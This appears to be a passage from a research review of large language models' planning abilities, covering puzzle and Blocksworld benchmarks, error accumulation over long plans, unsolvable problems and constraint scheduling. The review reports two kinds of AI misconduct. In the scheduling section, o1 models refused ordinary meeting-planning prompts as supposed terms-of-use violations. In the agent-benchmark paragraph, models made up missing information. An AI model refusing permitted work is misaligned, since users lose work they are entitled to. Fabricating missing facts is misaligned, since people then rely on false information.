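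Corrêa and colleagues probably did not see the model's full reasoning, so there is some doubt about which domains it recognised. They write that Gemini models expose their reasoning tokens, and they used Google's official interface. But Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, cite Google's documentation that the public interface provides only a high-level summary. A mention of Sokoban in a summary is good evidence that the model recognised that domain, but the absence of Childsnack is much weaker evidence that the model failed to recognise it, because the summary may have left it out.

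The interface also reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, a count that doesn't depend on the summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more of them on obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its failures may have come from running out of tokens.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) more recently found a much larger effect of names. The experiment renamed the predicates of Blocksworld a few at a time and left the problems otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and forbidden actions. The shortest plan for each problem had at most 12 actions, and o1-preview had solved nearly all problems of about that size two years earlier. A starting score of 67.5% is well below what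 reasoning models can do, so the result is weak evidence of how the best of them cope with new names.

### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they concede that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. Bohnet and colleagues report results for Gemini 3 Pro that seem to contradict this. They built large Blocksworld problems in which a few target blocks, buried in separate towers, have to form a new tower. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

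shortest length = 2 × (blocks lying on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

In one problem, the goal is to put block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks lie on top of b3 and three on top of b16. Moving those ten to the table takes 20 actions, and putting b3 on b16 takes two more, for a total of 22.

Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. The planner LAMA began to fail, or to return ever longer plans, at about 25 blocks. A* with the LM-Cut heuristic, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none of the problems. The researchers also restated the problems as edits to a graph, with nodes for blocks and a "root" for the table. Gemini still found shortest plans in this form, although it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently after 150.

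The planners had only 60 seconds per problem here, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The design of the problems matters even more, because with one target per tower, the deadlocks that make shortest Blocksworld plans hard to find never arise. Clearing each target and then building the tower always gives a shortest plan, so a model that has learned this method only has to carry it out accurately.

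Bohnet and colleagues also tried problems with two targets in each tower, where the recipe works less well. Gemini solved about 58% of them, the same share as before, but only 10% with a shortest plan. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. On the original problems, Gemini found a shortest plan for only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models follow the optimum with "near-perfect precision".

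The study also found that Gemini's reasoning grew steadily longer, at about 47 tokens for every action in the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model simulates the plan step by step. The pattern fits that account, but it would also appear if the model simply drafted each action several times before answering.

### What a plan costs

Reasoning models are a very expensive way to solve problems that planners can also solve. In September 2024, running 100 PlanBench problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. The planner Fast Downward solved them on a personal computer for practically nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) call the costs of reasoning models "large and unpredictable" and report a case study in which other ways of spending the same money on extra computation did just as well.

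The gap in computing resources is no smaller for the competition tasks. Corrêa and colleagues' planners needed one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. The planners were limited to 8 GiB of memory and might have solved more tasks with a higher limit.

Cost is a good reason to choose a planner, but it isn't evidence that a model can't plan. The cost also depends on how one uses the model. One can ask it once per domain for a heuristic, a short program that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and let an ordinary planner use that heuristic on every task instead of asking the model for each plan. Corrêa keeps an online *leaderboard* of such programs. With heuristics written by GPT-5, the planner Pyperplan solved 450 of 720 tasks from the same eight domains, including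 all 90 in Miconic. GPT-5 solved 35 of 45 Miconic tasks when it wrote the plans itself. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but the comparison suggests that GPT-5 can express in a program how to solve Miconic problems that it can't reliably work through on its own.

### Unfamiliar domains

Kambhampati objected that fine-tuning turns planning into retrieval. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small model, on 40,000 problems with their plans, drawn from ten competition domains. The model then wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but it solved none of the 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

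The model's failed plans there were in correct PDDL and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had evidently learned something general about which actions are allowed, but not about how to choose between them.

Belcamino and colleagues then changed the training in several ways. When they removed timestamps and brackets from the plans but kept the actions the same, the score on Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. They also tried reinforcement learning with rewards from VAL, which gave 1 point for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that was executable but missed the goal, and −0.1 for one that broke a precondition. This recovered most of the lost score on Blocksworld, but the score on the two new domains was still zero. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) had reported a similar failure, in which a fine-tuned model given an unseen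 domain often repeated actions from its training domains.

How far this applies to large models is unclear. Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested only one model of modest size on two new domains, and that ten training domains may be too few for general planning ability to emerge. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much larger, have had far more varied training, and solved hundreds of tasks after seeing examples only from other domains. But the eight domains those tasks came from were all public, and both models had probably read about them. The closest available test of an unseen domain is Gemini's performance on domains it failed to recognise when they were disguised with random strings, and it did well on those.

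Domains that researchers invent for a study are a cleaner test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) introduces two, one about assigning network traffic to servers and the other about moving hospital patients between beds. It tests GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which is a reasoning model. Even for these older models, the new domains were not consistently harder than Blocksworld or Logistics. However, the actions had meaningful names and English descriptions, so the models could draw on information about servers and hospitals from their training data.

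Formal planning tasks also give the model all the information at the start, which real tasks often don't. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) is based on a game in which players get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded on fewer than 30% of the hardest instances. They usually began with a sensible strategy, but tended to get stuck in loops after a wrong turn. Among models with similar world knowledge, success rates differed by up to 20 percentage points once reasoning models were included. The paper's tentative explanation is that training for reasoning improves planning itself, separately from what the model knows.

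### Problems with no solution

A good planner should also notice when a goal is impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 PlanBench problems unsolvable by adding one fact to each goal. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them unsolvable. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it wrote a full plan that could not work. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models almost never called a problem unsolvable, whether or not it was.

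There is little newer evidence on whether models can recognise unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten such tasks, which their models recognised in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, more than half of their correct verdicts concerned a single task, in which a robot had no gripper that could ever pick up a ball. The models wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. The study appeared in October 2026, but the researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the 8.9% should not be read as a current figure. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether models can recognise unsolvable tasks.

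*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models on a broader range of tasks for AI assistants. GPT-5 was the best at recognising impossible tasks. Models in general were much better at spotting a contradiction stated in the instructions than at noticing that necessary information was missing, and they often made up the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly when the researchers removed a tool that the task required. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues observe that this benchmark has no formal model for checking each action, so its results are not directly comparable with those for o1-preview.

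Impossible problems may remain difficult even for models that plan well. A model can write a plan by finding one useful action at each step, but to establish that no plan exists, it has to rule out every alternative, by search or by a general argument. *ACPBench Hard*, a benchmark of the separate skills that planning involves, found that even the largest models it tested could not reliably identify which actions a given state allows. With a few exceptions, all of them scored below 65%, including the reasoning models. A model that can't reliably identify the allowed actions can still find a plan if it notices a good one at each step, but it can't be trusted to have considered all the others.

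## Why accuracy falls as plans get longer

In nearly every study that varies the length of a problem, accuracy falls as the solution gets longer, although GPT-5 has written a valid plan of 1,729 actions. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Small errors may multiply over a long plan. The model may lose track of the state, making later steps more likely to be wrong than earlier ones. It may be unable to search, and so fail to recover when a promising choice leads to a dead end. Or the test may require more output than the model can write.

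### How small errors multiply

Much of this research uses the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player has to rebuild it on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move all the other disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them on top of it, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A puzzle with n disks needs 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks.

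If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it gets all N moves right with probability p^N:

| Disks | Moves | 99.5% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 66% |

A model with 99.5% accuracy per move would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle somewhere between five and ten disks, although its accuracy on each move stays the same. Small improvements in that accuracy also let a model complete much longer plans. Cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the length at which a model succeeds half the time from about 690 moves to about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument to criticize benchmarks of short tasks, where such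 an improvement would hardly show.

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant throughout the plan and that the model never corrects a mistake, and both assumptions affect the result.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of the problem is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Apple. It tested models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger, and a simulator checked every move. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. In the third, Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

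The group compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, with 25 answers for each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on the largest.

The number of reasoning tokens grew with the size of the puzzle at first, then began to fall near the point where accuracy reached zero, although the models were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues take the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how much extra reasoning can help.

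They also tried adding a solution algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence, because the algorithm supplied there tells the model to try every possible move and backtrack when stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

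A constant error rate doesn't easily explain where the first mistake occurs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. An error rate of 2% per move would put the first mistake at about move 50 on average, but it would also cause mistakes in nearly half of the 31-move solutions. The model also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Either its error rate rose with the size of the puzzle or it approached the larger puzzles differently.

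### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), arguing that the collapse came from the design of the tests. He credits most of the reply to the model Claude Opus. Only some of his objections are right.

The first concerns output limits. Lawsen originally calculated that the solutions would not fit within the models' token limits, but he had assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. His corrected figure is about ten tokens per move. At that rate, a ten-disk solution takes some 10,000 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit allows twelve or thirteen disks. The models failed at eight or nine, so they did not run out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no truncated answers in tests with up to eight disks. Shojaee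 and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks from the November 2025 revision of their paper.

Lawsen's fallback argument is that models choose to stop early. He cites a model that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but not those in which a model makes a wrong move a fifth of the way through, because a model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list.

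Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so their success confirms that they knew the method, but not that they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand.

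His objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original paper had counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes just 11 crossings. Neither the length of the solution nor the number of possible arrangements can explain that failure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula by which three pairs and a boat can be arranged in only 128 ways, including the unsafe ones.

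A later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have this trouble when Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. It had little difficulty with the two-person boat puzzles, including the one with three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably got 100 pairs across in about 200 crossings. That solution is long but repetitive, since two pairs can always cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the solutions are far shorter but there are few safe ways to make each crossing.

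The same study's Tower of Hanoi results support Apple's conclusion. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached, so that no single answer had to be long. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, usually making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

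Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and over thousands of tokens an unlucky pick becomes likely. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed at the same sizes or sooner. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but a model can still assign the highest probability to a wrong token.

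### Slips in a method the model knows

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think such miscalculations account for the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not help, and the prompt gave a rule that uses the binary form of a move's number to find which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

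Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. At each step, the model should attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, the resulting errors build up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. From this picture they derive a formula for accuracy:

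accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is the amount of noise and q is roughly the number of ways a token can plausibly go wrong. Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Under this formula, slowly accumulating noise can look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate per step that gave 98% at 50 steps would still give 93% at 200.

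The formula fitted the results well on nearly all of the eight tasks. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the formula fitted there too once the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure. However, r and q are set separately for each model and task, and a version of the formula with uncorrelated errors fits about as well. The results are therefore strong evidence against a constant, independent error rate, but weaker evidence that attention causes the errors.

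Earlier mistakes may also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out, and found that accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Models were more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

If the accumulated text is the problem, removing it should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Each move used a fresh request containing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model, GPT-4.1 mini, returned one move and the new position. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, whereas it rises within one long answer.

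Even a low, stable error rate would ruin a solution of over a million moves, so the system also chose each move by vote. It kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the chance of choosing the right move with a lead of k votes is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

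This shows that even a small model can make any one of the moves. The model did not plan a million steps ahead, though, because the researchers supplied the strategy and a program kept track of the position. The result is consistent with Gemini's failure when asked for a few moves at a time, because that test had no voting and one mistake was enough to fail.

### Corridors and swaps

Two studies from 2026 found that accuracy starts to fall much earlier, at 20 or 30 steps. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The player solves it by moving in one direction until the box reaches the target. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, in four orientations, and counted only the exact string of moves as correct. Accuracy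 declined consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

A corridor requires no search, and the model only has to keep track of a number. Monti and colleagues therefore blame counting, and a model may well miscount a row of identical characters. They first described the result as suggesting "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The abstract of the published version instead attributes it to errors that accumulate when a model writes its answer in one pass, which fits the evidence better.

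Token use kept rising with the length of the corridor, without the fall in reasoning effort that Apple had reported. In long corridors, the models often repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Not all reasoning models, therefore, give up early on problems that are too hard for them.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on a puzzle that involves putting up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The newest model was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% at 10 swaps and 34% at 30.

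This puzzle needs no search either, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the solution exactly one step closer. The prompt also required the models to write down the new order after every swap, so they evidently lost track of the state even when it was written down.

Guo and colleagues model this with an error rate that rises with every step. For GPT-4o, it starts at 2% and grows by a tenth of a percentage point per swap, which gives

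accuracy ≈ e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

for d swaps. This reaches 50% at about 22 swaps. A constant 2% would reach it at about 35. They argue that the rise comes from attention spreading over a growing text and that it sets an architectural ceiling.

The evidence that the error rate rises is good, but the evidence for an architectural ceiling is weak. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise. Training on correct solutions improved accuracy by just 0.9 points, which they take as evidence of a ceiling, but they tried it only on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 5,000 examples. The reasoning models ran at medium or default effort, so their 50% points are lower bounds. Visible output was also capped at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest answers.

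### What tools change

On problems that needed more than 20 swaps, the models in Guo and colleagues' study solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% with a solver. The solver did all the planning. The model only had to give it the starting and target orders and report the result, and the remaining failures were mostly formatting and copying errors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement from using a solver is an upper limit on what tools can contribute.

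Tools helped much less in the Sokoban corridors. There, GPT-5-mini had to describe the corridor in PDDL before a classical planner could solve it. Its descriptions had syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs. More often, the PDDL was well formed but described a corridor of the wrong length. The planner then returned a correct plan for that corridor, because it can work out the moves without mistakes but can't correct the description it receives. GPT-5-mini was the only model tested this way, because the others that Monti and colleagues tried could not use the tools reliably.

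### Where search does matter

The Tower of Hanoi, the corridors and the swapping puzzle can be solved without search by following simple rules, so an inability to search can't explain the failures on them. It better explains failures on River Crossing with five pairs, or on ordinary Sokoban, where a move that looks reasonable can lead to a dead end several moves later.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models search badly partly because the worked solutions they learn from usually leave out failed attempts. The researchers trained small models on failed branches as well, each labelled with the point to which the solver should return. On a maze-like task in which the model saw only the exits from its current position, this raised the success rate by 72.7 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. On Blocksworld, with 3 to 12 blocks,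 the gain was 13 points. The difference makes sense because backtracking is essential in a maze with hidden dead ends but avoidable in Blocksworld. However, the model had help from a program that deleted the failed branch from its text whenever the model signalled a return to an earlier point.

### Is there a fixed ceiling?

A limit of 19 to 31 steps can't be a general limit on plan length. A model needs about 99.96% accuracy per action to have even a 50% chance of writing 1,729 valid actions in a row without repairing any mistakes. At GPT-4o's starting error rate of 2%, the chance would be less than one in a trillion.

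GPT-5 is newer than most of the models Guo and colleagues tested, but the limit varies even within one model family. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 50% at 29 swaps in Guo and colleagues' puzzle, but in Apple's experiments it solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves. A constant error rate per step that gives 50% accuracy at 29 steps would give about 0.2% at 255, and a rising error rate would give even less.

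Part of the explanation is probably how much each step depends on earlier steps. GPT-5's longest plan was for Miconic, the lift domain, where the next action depends on the lift's position and one or two passengers. Delivering one passenger never undoes another's delivery, and an unnecessary trip makes the plan longer but not invalid. In the swapping puzzle, the model has to copy a list of similar items at every step, and one wrong entry makes all the later lists wrong.

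The way a problem is written also seems to matter. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply long numbers after rewriting them as polynomials, so that every digit had a label showing its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. PDDL may help in the same way because it gives every passenger and block its own name, whereas the squares of a Sokoban corridor all look alike.

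Gemini 3.1 Pro was also allowed more reasoning on the competition tasks, with a token limit twice that of the Sokoban study. None of these experiments separates the effects of the model, the task and the token limit. Separating them would require testing a current model at full effort on problems that need the same number of steps but differ in how much the model has to remember from one step to the next.

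## Scheduling, and whether equivalent problems get equivalent answers

The same scheduling problem can be written in many ways, because reordering the constraints or renaming the tasks does not change which schedules are feasible. Researchers have used this to test whether models can satisfy many constraints at once, and whether they still can when only the description changes.

### A workshop with two machines

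Suppose a workshop has two machines, A and B, and each can handle one job at a time. Job 1 needs A for 3 hours, then B for 2. Job 2 needs B for 2 hours, then A for 1. The aim is to finish both as early as possible. This is a small job-shop problem, and here are three attempts at it, with times in hours from the start:

| Attempt | Job 1 on A | Job 1 on B | Job 2 on B | Job 2 on A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
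| Shortest | 0–3 | 3–5 | 0–2 | 3–4 | Feasible, 5 hours |
| Double-booked | 0–3 | 3–5 | 0–2 | 2–3 | Not feasible: both jobs use A from 2 to 3 |
| One job at a time | 0–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 7–8 | Feasible, 8 hours |

No schedule can take less than five hours, because job 1 needs that long by itself. The double-booked schedule also ends after five hours and keeps each job's steps in order, but it starts job 2 on A an hour before job 1 finishes there. The eight-hour schedule is wasteful but breaks no constraint. Its optimality gap, the percentage by which it is longer than the best schedule, is 60%.

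In a job shop without deadlines, doing one job at a time always gives a feasible schedule, however many jobs and machines there are. So if a model can't produce a feasible schedule for such a problem, the reason can't be that one is hard to find.

The description could also start with the other job: "Job 2 needs B for 2 hours, then A for 1. Job 1 needs A for 3 hours, then B for 2." This changes only the order in which the text introduces the jobs. The steps within each job must still happen in the same order, so the same schedules are feasible, and a model that understands both descriptions should do equally well on them.

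### The first reasoning models

When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini in 2024, the scheduling results were much more uneven than those for small Blocksworld problems:

| Test | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 220 problems | not tested | 96% |
| Graph colouring, 50 harder problems | 64% | 50% |
| Calendar scheduling | not tested | 94% |
| Travel planning (itineraries of three to seven days) | 10% | 1.7% |
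| Trip planning (ten cities) | 4% | 1% |
| Meeting planning | refused | refused |

o1-mini solved 96% of the easier colouring problems, compared with 16% for GPT-4. In travel planning, o1-preview did little better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had solved 4.4%, and in trip planning both o1 models fell short of Gemini 1.5 Pro's earlier result. Meeting planning has no score because both o1 models flagged the prompts as a possible violation of the terms of use.

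Up to ten rounds of feedback from an external verifier raised o1-preview's score from 64% to 94% on the harder colouring problems and from 10% to 65% in travel planning. On calendar scheduling, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 97% with a verifier for $2.48, while o1-mini scored 94% for $2.70.

### Feasible schedules in early 2026

Newer models have faced different tests. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, gave six of them 200 optimization problems of ten kinds, four of which involve scheduling. The models had to return a complete solution without writing code, and a program checked every constraint. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had about 55,000 tokens for reasoning, while Gemini used its default setting. The table shows how often each solution was feasible, with 20 problems of each kind:

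| Model | Job shop | Staff shifts | Project planning | Crew assignment | All ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 95% | 85% | 5% | 0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 80% | 25% | 5% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 65% | 10% | 0% | 50.5% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 70% | 10% | 0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 44.5% |

There are so few problems of each kind that the gap between 95% and 80% is only three problems. The differences between kinds of problem are much larger. GPT-5.2 Pro found an optimal or nearly optimal schedule for 70% of the job-shop problems but a feasible schedule for only one project.

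In most of the project-planning errors, the models gave tasks fewer periods than they needed, and Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misread how durations work. The same errors could also appear if the models and the checker count periods differently. A three-period task that starts in period 1 finishes in period 3 if the finishing period counts as part of the task, and in period 4 if it doesn't. If a model counts the finishing period and the checker doesn't, every task looks one period too short. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that models can't schedule projects.

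Another 18 of the 1,200 attempts failed because the model reached its token limit while still reasoning, and these counted as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most attempts without a usable answer (13 of 200), which partly explains why it did no better than its predecessor.

### Problems from the scheduling literature

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, published in August, tested thirteen models on 1,132 problems from collections that scheduling researchers have long used. They come from six families:

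- 262 job-shop problems, with between 6 and 100 jobs.
- 400 project-scheduling problems, in which activities share limited resources and some must finish before others start.
- 300 project-scheduling problems that also offer several ways of doing each activity, with different durations and resource needs.
- 69 nurse-rostering problems covering four weeks.
- 80 nurse-rostering problems covering one week.
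- 21 university timetabling problems.

A program turned each problem into English by filling in templates. Two people compared 100 of the texts with the originals and found no errors in meaning. Models had to write out the whole schedule, and a separate checker for each problem family tested whether it was feasible.

On the full set, with varied wording, GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came next with 29.5%, and the average over all thirteen models was 15.2%. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the job-shop problems, including all 80 of the hardest, but only 4% of the 200 hardest project-scheduling problems and one of the 21 timetabling problems.

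The models performed similarly on the four-week nurse rosters, each solving between 56% and 70% of them. The best was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that solved only 4.9% of problems overall. Nearly all of the feasible schedules that GPT-5.4 produced were for these rosters, and it came last overall.

A feasible schedule can still be far from optimal. When the problems were worded plainly, GPT-5.5's median optimality gap was 4.3%, but the mean was 747% because a few of its schedules were many times worse than the best known. The paper doesn't explain these extreme cases. Some could be job-shop schedules that run nearly all operations one at a time, which avoids conflicts but is very slow when there are many machines.

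### Where the wording matters

Sharma and Sharma also wrote 470 of the problems in several versions. The plain version keeps standard names and the original order. Another only shuffles the constraints, a third only changes the theme (machines and jobs might become film studios and scenes), and a fourth only rephrases the sentences. The fully varied version makes all three changes. Unlike the obfuscated planning problems, all the versions use sensible names.

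GPT-5.5's score fell from 84.0% in plain wording to 61.5% under full variation, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's fell from 52.1% to 37.2%. The results for each family show where the losses occurred:

| Family (matched problems) | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, varied | Gemini 3 Flash, plain | Gemini 3 Flash, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop (100) | 98% | 98% | 11% | 11% |
| Projects (100) | 82% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
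| Projects with a choice of methods (100) | 89% | 53% | 91% | 43% |
| Nurse rostering, four weeks (69) | 65.2% | 63.8% | 65.2% | 59.4% |
| Nurse rostering, one week (80) | 100% | 91.2% | 85% | 85% |
| Timetabling (21) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly the whole drop comes from project scheduling. Under full variation, GPT-5.5 solved 106 fewer problems, 98 of them projects, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 70 fewer, 66 of them projects. The general conclusion that models are sensitive to wording is therefore too broad for these two, which were very sensitive to it in project scheduling but barely affected in the other kinds of problem.

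The way the texts state precedence is a likely reason. A job-shop text lists all the steps of a job together and in order, and the shuffling never separates them. A project text spreads the same kind of information over many sentences. Rephrasing can also change which activity a sentence names first, so that one sentence says the survey must finish before digging starts, and another says painting can't start until plastering has ended. If a model misreads or overlooks one such sentence among hundreds, its schedule is probably infeasible.

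The size of the search doesn't explain the drop, because the varied problems are equivalent to the originals. For the simpler kind of project, a schedule that does one activity at a time is feasible if it respects every precedence. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 82 of 100 such projects in plain wording. This makes it less likely that the project-planning failures in the study by Tso and colleagues came from a general inability to schedule projects.

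### Shuffled constraints and the noise control

To find out which of the three changes matters, Sharma and Sharma compared the schedules by violation rate, which is the number of broken hard constraints divided by the number of assignments. The double-booked schedule for the workshop has four assignments and breaks one constraint, so its violation rate is 0.25.

Shuffling a problem's text can change a model's violation rate by chance. To control for this, the researchers took 150 problems and made three versions of each kind of change, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the shuffle). They then measured how much a model's violation rate differed between shuffles. An effect counts as larger than noise only if the typical change from plain to shuffled text is clearly greater than the typical change between two shuffles.

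Shuffling passed this test for five of the thirteen models. Changing the theme passed for none, and rephrasing only for Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the median change in violation rate for the five models, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Model | Feasible, full set | Plain to shuffled | Between two shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.5% | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 0.091 | 0.048 |
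| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.9% | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All five models almost always failed to produce a feasible schedule, so shuffling mostly turned one infeasible schedule into a different infeasible one. This is evidence that their behaviour is unstable, but it is weak evidence about how models that can solve the problems would behave.

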